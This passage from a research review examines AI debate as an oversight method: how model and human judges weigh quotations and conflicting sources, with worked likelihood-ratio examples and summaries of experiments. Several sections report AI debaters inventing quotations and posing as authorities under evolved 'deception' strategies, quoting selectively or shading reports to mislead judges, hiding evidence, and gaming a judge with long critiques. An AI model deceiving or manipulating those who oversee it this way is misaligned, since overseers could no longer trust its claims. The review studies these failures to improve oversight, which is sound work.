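These probabilities are invented, and a real judge would rarely have good data on how often inspectors miss a service. The calculation is still useful because it shows what the debaters should argue about. If Debater A finds log entries for work on days when the site was closed, the judge might raise the probability of a false entry from 0.2 to 0.4. The log's ratio then drops to 1.5, and the odds for A rise to 9/1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86%. If Debater B shows instead that the inspector never asked for the log,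 the judge might raise the probability of a mistaken report from 0.1 to 0.45. The report's ratio then falls to 2, and the odds for A fall to 2 to 3, or 40%.

### Why copies add nothing

Now suppose Debater A also quotes a newspaper article that repeats the inspector's sentence. The tool verifies this quotation too. A judge who treats the article as another source with a ratio of 9 gets

1 × 9 × 9 × 1/3 = 27

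which is a 96% chance that A is right. This counts the inspector's work twice. Since the judge already has the report, the article's ratio should be

P(article, given the report and no service) / P(article, given the report and a service).

A reporter who copies the report without checking it is equally likely to do so whether the inspector is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Ten more such copies would not change them.

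A reporter who called the mechanic before publishing would add some evidence. If the reporter would print the sentence with probability 0.9 when it was true and 0.6 when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and the odds would rise to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

Sources can also depend on each other without copying. Two inspectors who consult the same incomplete database may separately make the same mistake. Multiplying the ratios for the report and the log assumes that, once we know whether a service took place, knowing what one document contains doesn't help us predict the other. The judge should therefore ask how each author got the information. Identical phrases and shared errors suggest a common origin. In the dam debate, the opponent can search the file for that origin, but in a debate about web pages, the debaters may not know where a page's author got a claim.

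Repetition can mislead language models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two tables about a fictional person, building or organisation. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. The team also invented the sources, so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real newspapers. The team measured how much the probability of each answer changed when each table was given a source.

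All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one, and 11 favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating information from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Schuster and colleagues used further training to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences between sources.

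A judge's stated view of a source may not predict how it will decide. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answer significantly contradicted the model's behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. They tested fairly small models that are now more than a year old, so current judges may do better. A developer can check how a judge behaves by adding copies of a source to a debate and seeing whether the verdict changes.

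### How models choose when sources conflict

In the *ECon* experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave two 2024 models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, 120 questions, each with two passages supporting different answers. They read the responses to see how each model handled the conflict. Sonnet picked a side without a reasonable explanation in 24% of cases and Haiku in 38%.

The models seldom based their choice on which passage was more reliable. Sonnet did so in 9% to 11% of cases and Haiku in 3% to 7%, depending on whether the model already had an answer. The printed examples don't name an author or publisher, so the models had little basis for judging reliability. Models were more likely to choose without explanation when they had given one of the two answers before seeing the passages. The rate rose from 21% to 28% for Sonnet and from 35% to 46% for Haiku. Differences of this size are uncertain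 with only 120 questions, but a judge may be using prior knowledge as an unstated tiebreaker.

Models can also fail to notice that two passages conflict. In a separate test with pairs of short passages, GPT-4 found 66% of the conflicts and GPT-3.5-turbo only 20%. Conflicts were harder to find when the passages disagreed on only one of four facts. Newer models still have trouble acting on a conflict. The four judges that Xu tested in 2026 named a winner on 21% to 48% of claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence.

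Ge and colleagues tested whether models do better if they know more about their sources. They collected 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and saved the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators also saw conflict in a smaller set of 287.

The team took ratings of publishers from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Where the site had no rating, a language model searched for the publisher's history and wrote a summary. Ge and colleagues used this information in three ways:

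- They removed pages from publishers with low credibility before the model saw them.
- They ranked passages by relevance plus a weighted credibility score, so that reliable passages were more likely to reach the model.
- They gave the model a description of each publisher alongside the passage.

Ge and colleagues report that the models checked facts significantly better when they used source information effectively. Raw accuracy can be misleading on this test because the correct answer is "no" for 236 of the 287 human-confirmed conflicts, so a model that always said "no" would be right 82% of the time. Ge and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives both answers equal weight.

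*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a much smaller gain from a preliminary experiment. Asking a model to assess the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 85.03 to 85.19. Ge and colleagues used outside ratings instead, but the tasks also differed, so this is only weak evidence that outside ratings help more. Whoever runs a debate could attach such a rating to each quotation. The debaters could argue about whether the rating was deserved, but they could not set it themselves.

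### Judges with an incomplete official record

Sometimes one of the conflicting sources is an official record that the judge has good reason to trust. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested how model judges behave when such a record has gaps. The test used RFCs, the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. New RFCs sometimes replace old ones, and the publisher keeps an index of the replacements.

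The judge had to check an answer to a question about which RFC covered a topic on a particular date. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the RFC in the answer and a related one. The team removed sentences from the abstracts that would have revealed the replacement. In 48 cases the answer was wrong because another RFC had replaced the cited one by the date in the question. The team also wrote correct answers to catch judges that objected to any old RFC. Forty-eight of these cited an RFC that a later one had amended but not replaced.

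With a correct line from the index, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The team then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which then listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The abstracts still suggested that a newer document had replaced each one, so the judge had two sources that disagreed. The team counted an error as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason.

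| Judge | Errors caught, no record (of 24) | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning | False alarms, no record (of 48) | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

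The false alarms in the table are cases where the judge wrongly objected to an RFC that a later one had only amended. All four judges caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record at all, and they approved most of the answers they missed without comment. The same happened when the team deleted a different random half of the replacements, although the two selections overlapped. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not return any judge to its earlier level. Gemini caught 6 of the 24 errors, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none.

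A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. False alarms for these three judges also rose to about the same level as without a record. Gemma recovered only 5 of the 13 catches it had lost. Presenting the record as an unverified note had similar effects.

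Shah and colleagues suggest that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, when they could have weighed one against the other using likelihood ratios. The damaged record listed every document still in force as "in force", but also half of the replaced ones, so that listing was 1/0.5 = 2 times as probable for a document still in force as for a replaced one. If the abstracts gave a ratio of 9 for replacement, the combined evidence would still favor replacement by 9/2 = 4.5 to 1. If they gave a ratio of only 1.5, the record would outweigh them. The judges could not have done this calculation exactly, because they did not know how much of the record was missing. A warning that included an estimate of how many replacements the record leaves out would help them approximate it.

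In a further exploratory run, Shah and colleagues let judges report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none. Gemini, at least, had left some conflicts unreported earlier because it had no suitable way to report them.

The experiment also shows a problem with preferring newer documents. Among pairs with nearly identical titles, GPT-5.5 caught all 33 replaced RFCs when it had no record, but it also wrongly objected to 8 of the 33 that a later RFC had only amended. Some of these objections are defensible, because the later document sometimes introduced a new version of a protocol. In a pilot, the older model Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 43 of 48 correct answers about a date before the replacement existed. After the team added two worked examples to the model's instructions, it objected to only 5.

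The size of the effect depends on the items. In the pilot, Claude lost 1 of the 11 catches it had made without a record, compared with 8 of 17 in the main experiment. All the items came from one collection of technical standards. An opposing debater might have prevented some of the silent approvals by quoting the newer abstract, but Shah and colleagues did not include any debaters.

### Debaters who cite web pages

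*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where reliable and unreliable sources often conflict. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. Half of the 68 human judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed, among other things, that the virus was man-made.

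The debaters could cite a collection of web pages containing both accurate information and misinformation. The team built it from the top 15 search results for each claim, searched further for misinformation where necessary, and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts. They tried to keep the expanded text faithful to the original pages, but a debater could still cite a page for words that GPT-4o had written, and the judges could not open the page to check.

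Judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it. After consultancy they were right 60.0% of the time, down from 61.4%. Comparing debate with consultancy is not entirely fair to consultancy, because the team chose the 51 debate judges from the consultancy group for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. The debate judges' improvement over their own starting answers is better evidence that the debates helped.

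Rahman and colleagues also used model judges and published their instructions. They told the standard judge to evaluate the credibility of cited sources and to ask about the strength and relevance of citations, but left it to decide which sites were credible. Other model judges played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. They were also told to consider credibility, but to count evidence as verified only if it came with a web address. The instructions mentioned no other check. "Verified" therefore meant much less here than in the hidden-story experiments, where a program had matched the words against the source.

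GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time with the standard instructions and 78.5% when it played a person whose background the debaters knew. The two sets of instructions also differed in many ways besides their wording about sources, so these figures cannot show what effect that wording had.

The collection may have made source quality unusually informative. Rahman and colleagues say that factual sources support the true version of each claim and misinformation sources endorse the false one. A judge who recognised a reputable web address could therefore get many claims right without following the argument. Recognising the source would not help with the inspector's report and the owner's log, since either could be wrong and neither comes from a known source of misinformation.

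## The case for presuming verified quotations over unchecked arguments

When both debaters have a verified quotation, the judge can at least compare the two quotations. The judge can't do this in the version of the dam debate where Debater B quotes the log entry for the March service and Debater A has only the unverifiable argument from the rising water. A judge can decide such a dispute by favouring the side with the verified quotation, and can apply this rule more or less strictly.

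### Three strengths of the rule

- Under the weak rule, the judge gives no weight to a quotation that the tool has not matched. Arguments in the debaters' own words keep whatever weight the judge thinks they deserve.
- Under the middle rule, the judge also accepts the point that a verified quotation supports, unless the opponent answers it. An answer is either another verified quotation that contradicts it or changes its meaning, or an objection that the judge can check by rereading the quotation itself.
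- Under the strict rule, the judge also disregards every claim that has no verified quotation behind it, even if the opponent has quoted nothing.

The weak rule removes material without making the judge accept anything, so it isn't really a presumption. The middle rule creates a presumption that puts a burden of production on the opponent. Once the opponent answers, the presumption ends and the judge weighs the two sides as usual.

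| Material in the debate | Weak rule | Middle rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debater B's log entry, matched against the file | The judge weighs it | The judge accepts that the service took place | The judge accepts that the service took place |
| Debater A's argument from the water levels | The judge weighs it | The judge weighs it, but not as an answer to the log entry | The judge keeps the quoted levels and ignores the conclusion |
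| A quotation that is not in the file | No weight | No weight | No weight |

Debater A can win under the weak rule if the argument is convincing enough. Under the middle rule, Debater A loses the point about the March service but could still argue that the owner neglected the gate in some other way. Under the strict rule, Debater A has only a list of times and water levels left.

Khan and colleagues used the weak rule in their hidden-story debates. They warned the model judge that unverified quotations "should not be trusted", and repeated the warning just before the verdict. Otherwise the judge could choose whichever answer seemed most likely to be correct. One instruction was closer to the strict rule, since it had the judge consider whether it could trust each side's arguments "based on verified quotes", but they never told the judge to ignore reasoning.

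The debaters were preparing for a stricter judge than the one they faced. According to their instructions, verified quotations were "crucial", debaters would lose points for unverified ones, and they should point out when an opponent had quoted nothing. The judge's instructions contained no points system.

### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for favouring verified quotations has four premises:

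1. Inventing evidence costs a debater almost nothing.
2. The tool reliably establishes whether certain words are in the source.
3. A debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it.
4. When a debater quotes misleadingly, the opponent can supply what is missing.

A judge can use a likelihood ratio to decide how much an unanswered verified quotation should count. Let *h* be the probability that the debater with the correct answer ends the debate as the only one with such a quotation on the decisive point, and *w* the probability that the debater with the wrong answer does. The likelihood ratio in favour of the side with the quotation is *h*/*w*. If *h* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.15, the ratio is 4, and a judge who started at even odds should be 80% confident in that side. If *h* is 0.3 and *w* is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and the confidence 60%. The ratio is higher when honest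 debaters can usually find support, which raises *h*, and when opponents expose misleading quotations, which lowers *w*. Without a tool to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a suitable one, and *w* would rise towards *h*.

One might object that debaters can't easily get away with inventing evidence, because the opponent has read the file and will point out that the sentence isn't there. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The team ran hidden-story debates between copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, without checking quotations. Each debater followed a written strategy from one of seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, the team dropped half the strategies in each family based on their results and had a model write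 new variants of the rest. Strategies that won more debates also tended to have more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run of the smallest model. That figure includes a family of strategies the team deliberately kept bad, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among serious debaters.

In another run, deception overtook rationality in the last two of the twenty generations. An opponent who has read the source is a poor safeguard if the judge can't confirm anything the opponent reports from it. If the opponent says a quoted sentence is not in the file, that is one more unchecked claim. With the quotation-checking tool, the judge can see that the quotation failed to match, and the opponent doesn't have to spend words pointing it out.

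The strategies that Reedi and colleagues published also suggest that inventing facts may not be the best way to fool such a judge. The instruction "You invent data" started with the lowest rating of the five in the deception family and had disappeared by generation 5. The later prompts mostly told debaters to pose as leading authorities and to claim that experts widely agreed with them. The weak rule doesn't cover such claims, because they aren't quotations.

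The tool never verifies words that aren't in the source, but it can reject a genuine quotation because of a copying error. This rarely mattered in the human-judged debates that Khan and colleagues ran. The team read the transcripts behind all 161 wrong verdicts, out of 953, and recorded what had contributed to each. They listed an honest debater's unverified quotation as a contributing cause in none of the wrong debate verdicts and in only 3% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. Honest quotations would fail more often if the sources were scanned or translated. A program that tolerated small differences would reject fewer of them, but it could also verify a quotation that left out the word "not".

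Finding a supporting passage was a bigger problem. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer chose quotations badly, often leaving out a passage that would have settled the question or repeating one from an earlier round. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to show with quotations. These percentages overlap because a verdict can have several causes. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates, so badly chosen quotations contributed to a wrong verdict in about 8% of all debates, and answers that were hard to quote contributed in about 3%.

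More capable debaters should choose better quotations. But honest debaters probably lack a good quotation more often than those 3 in 100 suggest, because the team looked only at debates that ended in a wrong verdict and used only questions that every reader with enough time had answered correctly from the story. It is still unclear how well the method would work when debaters have to draw on a much larger body of text, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

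An opponent can restore missing context only if they notice it is missing and have enough space to supply it. In 26% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had not responded adequately to the other side. Adding rounds doesn't reliably fix this. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as the debate went on. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds didn't improve the judges' accuracy either.

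The middle rule therefore shouldn't apply to a quotation that first appears when both sides write their last statements at the same time. The tool could also print the sentences before and after each match, so that the opponent doesn't have to use its limited words to quote them.

### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues also compared giving the judge both arguments and quotations, as in their main experiment, with giving it only one or the other. Separate copies of GPT-4-Turbo acted as judge, debaters and consultants. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. They describe the accuracy with quotations alone as "much higher" than with both.

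Accuracy was low without quotations, which is good evidence that they help. This fits Khan and colleagues' explanation that an expert with the wrong answer can lie more easily when no claim has to match the story. The improvement from removing arguments is more surprising, and seems to favour the strict rule. The team thinks that any free text makes the side with the wrong answer more persuasive. They kept the arguments in their main experiment because this was more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

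However, this did not test the strict rule, under which the judge reads the debaters' arguments and then has to ignore them. In the quotations-only condition, the debaters gave no arguments. A better test would give the same transcripts to two judges and tell only one to disregard unsupported claims. The questions also suited quotations, since careful readers had all been able to answer them from the text. If Debater A could only quote the time of the command and the water levels, the judge would have to work out unaided why they mattered.

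The comparison used a model judge, and people might do worse without any explanation of what they were reading. But in a survey during the preliminary experiments, 81% of the 16 human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding.

### Why better debaters quoted more

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, which reflects how often a debater persuades the judge. In a subset of these debaters, the stronger ones used more and longer verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo's quotations were mostly genuine. Claude 2.1 used more but shorter quotations, and both it and GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more fake ones. The team counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and shared no run of words with the story. Debaters also used more verified quotations when they could draft several arguments and submit the most persuasive,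 or revise an argument after criticism.

This result is weak support for the presumption because the experiment almost guaranteed it. The ratings came from a judge told to distrust unverified quotations, and the best debaters would probably have adapted to any other preference the judge had. The debaters were told that the judge would reward verified quotations. The model that criticised drafts was told to check that every quotation was exact. The model that picked the most persuasive draft could see which quotations had failed the match, and its instructions resembled the judge's.

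Differences between the models also complicate the comparison, since GPT-4-Turbo may have been better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at both copying text exactly and arguing. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the quotations. Testing that would require keeping the debaters the same and changing only the judge's rule.

### Getting a judge to apply the rule

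A model judge may not follow a rule just because its instructions state it. To test theirs, Khan and colleagues altered debates on 150 questions. They relabelled the verified quotations of either the correct or the incorrect debater as unverified, or removed the label, without changing the words. If the judge was using the labels, it should then have favoured the other debater more often. Under the early instructions, accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotations they altered.

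The rewritten instructions were more explicit about the labels and added advice to the part that guides the judge's reasoning before it answers. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotations were labeled unverified and low when the correct debater's were.

The relabelled quotations were genuine, so following the rule made the judge less accurate. This result is expected, but it also shows a drawback of the rule, since a mistaken label does more harm when a judge follows the rule more faithfully.

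Better instructions may not be enough. One bias that Khan and colleagues found in model judges is a tendency to give unverified quotations some credence even when told not to trust them. They call this sycophancy and describe the new instructions as a way to reduce it.

A program could enforce the weak rule by deleting failed quotations before the judge reads the debate, so the rule wouldn't depend on the judge following it. Debaters would need to see which quotations failed before submitting, so that honest ones could correct mistakes instead of losing the evidence. The middle and strict rules are harder to automate because somebody has to decide whether a reply answers a quotation, or whether a quotation supports the claim attached to it.

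GPT-4-Turbo is now a very old judge, and evidence about newer ones is mostly indirect. In 2025, Reedi and colleagues asked their judge only which point of view "seems right", without mentioning evidence in the instructions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 in opposite directions, but overall accuracy doesn't show how a judge treats a failed match.

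In a more closely related 2026 experiment with technical standards by Shah and colleagues, judges relied so heavily on an incomplete official record that they missed errors they had caught without it. A judge with the same habit might take "verified" to mean "true", which is the opposite of ignoring the labels. Whoever runs a debate can check for both problems by relabelling genuine quotations to see whether the judge notices the label, and by adding a verified but plainly mistaken sentence to the source to see whether the judge trusts the label too much.

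### True words chosen to mislead

A debater who can't invent quotations can still quote selectively. The crudest method is to cut a sentence so that its meaning changes. The program Khan and colleagues used could do this by accident. When it shortened an argument over the word limit and the cut fell inside a quotation, it closed the quotation there so that the matching tool could still check the fragment.

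More often, the quotation is complete but the debater misleads by leaving out other evidence. This was the main cause of error in consultancy, where no opponent could supply what was missing. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided the ones that would have proved them wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many errors in the earlier experiment with human consultants also arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking for contrary passages often didn't help, because if the consultant produced none, the judge couldn't tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding them.

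An opponent removes much of this uncertainty, because they have also read the source and want to find the contrary passage. Their reply works best when one short passage corrects the impression, as in the sample debate about the isotopes, where one line showed that the conversation took place at the dinner table rather than on the hike. But the opponent has to find that passage and have a turn left to quote it, and the judge has to understand why it matters.

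The opponent also needs a reason to correct the impression. Suppose Debater B can win either by quoting the rainfall records or by quoting passages that make a contractor look careless. Debater A has nothing to gain from defending the contractor if it wouldn't change the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a mathematical version of this problem, in which one debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation and the other can challenge any report. The judge rejects only reports that are wrong by more than a set amount, so a debater can shade every report slightly in the same direction and still win. The information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes an extra check for small errors that persist over many rounds, which makes shading harder but gives the judge more work. The model doesn't involve quotations,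 but a judge could similarly look for a slant across all of a debater's quotations as well as checking each one.

Selective quotation is especially hard to correct when it leaves out how common something is. Suppose the owner's log has 60 entries about the gate. Each entry has a 5% chance of mentioning a fault if the gate was in good order, and a 20% chance if the owner neglected it. If an entry drawn at random mentions a fault, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.05 = 4 in favour of neglect, which would take a judge from even odds to an 80% probability of neglect.

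Debater A does not draw at random. Debater A reads all 60 entries and quotes one that mentions a fault. Assuming that the entries are independent, the chance of finding at least one in the log of a gate in good order is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

For a neglected gate the chance is almost exactly 1, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05, and the judge should move only from 50% to 51%. The tool would verify the same sentence whether or not the owner had neglected the gate. A judge who applied the middle rule carelessly might take the verified sentence as proof of neglect, when it shows only that somebody once recorded a fault.

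Debater B's best reply is that only 3 of the 60 entries mention a fault, which is the expected number for a gate in good condition, while a neglected gate would average 12. But the matching tool can't verify "3 of 60" because it is a count, not a quotation, so the judge would have to disregard it under the strict rule.

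## When correct reasoning cannot be verified

A simple program could confirm that 3 of the log's 60 entries mention a fault, even though the quotation tool can't. Whether a claim can be verified therefore depends partly on the judge's tools and skills. A judge who can multiply, for example, needs no quotation to check a multiplication. Some correct arguments couldn't be verified even with such tools and skills, and a rule that favours verified quotations puts them at a disadvantage.

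### Why a true answer may have no quotation

Sometimes the answer is implicit in the whole text and no single sentence states it. Suppose the dam's owner habitually put off repairs. No log entry states this, but forty entries over six years record a job being moved to the following month. Michael and colleagues let debaters quote up to 250 characters a turn, which is enough for about three such entries. Three postponed jobs in six years would look normal, and the judge would have to take the other thirty-seven on trust.

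A true answer can also rest on something missing from the record. In the earlier example, the log would contain an entry like the one for 12 March with probability 0.6 if somebody serviced the gate and 0.2 if nobody did. A log with no such entry is therefore (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.6) = 2 times as probable if nobody serviced the gate as if somebody did. The missing entry is evidence of neglect, but Debater A has nothing to quote. A program that counted how often a word appears between two dates would help, although it would miss an entry in which the mechanic called the gate a sluice.

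In other debates, the evidence is easy to quote but hard to interpret. An engineer might be able to tell from the water levels that the gate never opened, even if the judge can't. Khan and colleagues point out that stronger models may contain knowledge that is hard to cite and that no particular tool can easily verify. They expect debates on other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics.

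Finally, the answer may depend on a chain of steps too long for the space available. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this problem in training on mathematical questions, where one model criticised another's reasoning before a weaker model judged it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's ratings replace human ones.) In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic soon dominated by writing long criticisms, which the judge tended to favour. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Michael and colleagues say that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow, which would leave a stalemate.

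### What went wrong in misjudged debates

The two hidden-story experiments give some idea of how often these problems matter. Michael and colleagues analysed their judges' mistakes in much the same way as Khan and colleagues did. The table compares Khan and colleagues' debates between GPT-4-Turbo models with Michael and colleagues' debates between people.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Khan and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
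|---|---|---|
| The correct debater used the evidence poorly | 67% | 46% |
| The correct debater didn't answer the opponent | 26% | 21% |
| The debate was hard to follow | 9% | 4% |
| The judge missed something clear | 25% | 38% |
| The judge relied on a false intuition | 5% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | not possible | 25% |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 26% | no such category |
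| The correct answer was only implicit | 14% | 4% |

The causes overlap, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Both teams counted an answer as implicit if reaching it took large inferences or guesses beyond the text.

The difference between 14% and 4% means little because both percentages come from few debates. The error rates that Khan and colleagues report imply roughly 60 wrong verdicts, so 14% is about eight debates. The percentages from Michael and colleagues fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so 4% is one debate. The two teams also chose different categories. A debate that Khan and colleagues would have labelled hard to show with quotations might fall under poor use of evidence in the other study, or under questions that depended on slight differences in meaning, which Michael and colleagues found in 8% of the debates with wrong verdicts.

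Better debaters could remove the problems in the first three rows, including poor use of evidence, which was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in both experiments. But Michael and colleagues acknowledge that more skill would also help the debater with the wrong answer. To reduce mistakes by judges, they suggest making the judge wait another round after the first one, and again after any change of mind.

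Better debaters can't find a quotation that doesn't exist, so some errors in the last two rows would remain, though perhaps few on questions like these. When Khan and colleagues pooled several people's verdicts on the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would not have helped if most judges had got the same questions wrong. The team doesn't know whether pooling mainly corrected mistakes by judges or by honest debaters. Correct answers may lack quotable support much more often in engineering or scientific disputes.

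### When a lone quotation points to the right answer

Suppose a judge decides for one side whenever only that side has a verified quotation for its answer. Let *c* be the probability that the debater with the correct answer finds such a quotation, and *w* the probability that the debater with the wrong answer does. Here *w* includes debates in which both sides find one, whereas the *w* in the earlier likelihood ratio counted only debates in which the wrong side alone did.

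If the two debaters' chances are independent, the debater with the correct answer is the only one with a quotation with probability *c*(1 − *w*). The debater with the wrong answer is the only one with probability *w*(1 − *c*). When the rule applies, the odds that it picks the correct answer are therefore

*c*(1 − *w*) to *w*(1 − *c*).

The rule is right more often than wrong if

*c*(1 − *w*) > *w*(1 − *c*)

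*c* − *cw* > *w* − *cw*

*c* > *w*.

If a question's answer is easy to quote, *c* might be 0.9 and *w* 0.6. The odds that the rule is right are then 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 to 1. If the answer is implicit, *c* might be only 0.3, with *w* still 0.6 because some sentence in the text seems to support the wrong answer. The odds are then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 2 to 7, so the rule is usually wrong.

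| Who has a verified quotation | Answer easy to quote | Answer implicit | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct side | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Only the wrong side | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Both sides | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Neither side | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

If half the questions are of each kind, the rule is right in half the debates it decides, which is no better than a coin toss.

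The rule is right more often than wrong whenever *c* > *w*, even if the two debaters' chances of finding a quotation are not independent. Let *b* be the probability that both find one. The rule is right with probability *c* − *b* and wrong with probability *w* − *b*, so the difference is always *c* − *w*. The odds that the rule is right do depend on *b*. With *c* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.6, *b* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. At 0.5 the odds are 4 to 1. At 0.6 the rule is never wrong, because the debater with the wrong answer is never the only one with a quotation.

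Doing better than a coin flip is also a weak standard, since a judge who reads the arguments may do much better. Suppose such a judge would be right in 70% of the debates that the rule decides. If a fifth of the questions have implicit answers, the rule is right in 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.312 of all debates and wrong in 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.132, so it is also about 70% accurate in the debates it decides. With a larger share of implicit answers, the judge should ignore the rule and weigh the arguments.

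All these numbers are illustrative. The error analyses don't supply real ones, because they cover only debates that ended in a wrong verdict. A developer could estimate *c* and *w* by running debates on questions with known answers and counting how often each side finds a quotation. Those questions would have to be similar to the ones the judge will face.

In the dam debate, each side's chance of finding a quotation also depends on which answer is true. Take the version in which Debater B quotes the log entry and Debater A argues from the water levels. If somebody maintained the gate, Debater B can probably find a record of it, while Debater A might still find a remark about rust. If nobody did, Debater A has to show an absence, while Debater B can often find some entry that sounds like maintenance. Using the same numbers as before:

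| What happened | A finds a quotation | B finds a quotation | Only A has one | Only B has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody maintained the gate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Nobody maintained the gate | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

A judge who starts at even odds and learns that only Debater B has a quotation should put the probability that somebody maintained the gate at 0.36/(0.36 + 0.42) = 46%. The quotation slightly weakens Debater B's case, because B would be even more likely to have the only quotation if nobody had maintained the gate. A lone quotation is better evidence when it comes from the side that usually has trouble finding one. If only Debater A had a quotation, the odds would be 2 to 1 in A's favour.

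This calculation uses only the fact that Debater B has some verified quotation, but the judge can also read what it says. A dated entry recording that the gate "opens fully" is harder to find in the log of a neglected dam than a vague mention of maintenance, and the simple rule does not take this difference into account. The earlier estimates gave the dated entry a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of Debater B.

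### A rule that overrode correct verdicts

Some automated fact-checkers already refuse to give a verdict unless they can trace it to a passage. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured the potential downside of such a requirement. They had a small open model judge 293 claims, 193 based on Wikipedia and 100 from real-world fact-checks. Working without debaters, the model read up to eight passages, marked whether each supported or refuted the claim, and gave a verdict.

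A program then checked the verdict against several rules. For example, a verdict of "supported" needed at least one passage that the judge had marked as supporting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. If the verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information".

The team examined 34 claims that the datasets listed as true or false but the system had marked as lacking evidence. For 33 of them, the judge had received all the evidence the datasets' annotators relied on. The judge declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a verdict but a rule overrode it.

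| Why the program overrode the verdict | Verdicts overridden | Verdicts that had been correct |
|---|---|---|
| A second check did not confirm who said what, and when | 8 | 7 |
| The verdict contradicted the judge's own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| The judge had marked no single passage as sufficient | 3 | 3 |
| The judge reported a conflict without support on both sides | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 10 |

In two of the three cases where no single passage was sufficient, two passages together proved the claim. The judge had marked each passage as partial support and correctly concluded that the claim was true. A debate judge who looks for one decisive quotation would make the same mistake as the program whenever an answer requires combining several passages.

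The check on who said what was too easy to trigger. It applied to any claim containing a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", and it overrode a correct verdict on the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because the program treated "states" as a verb.

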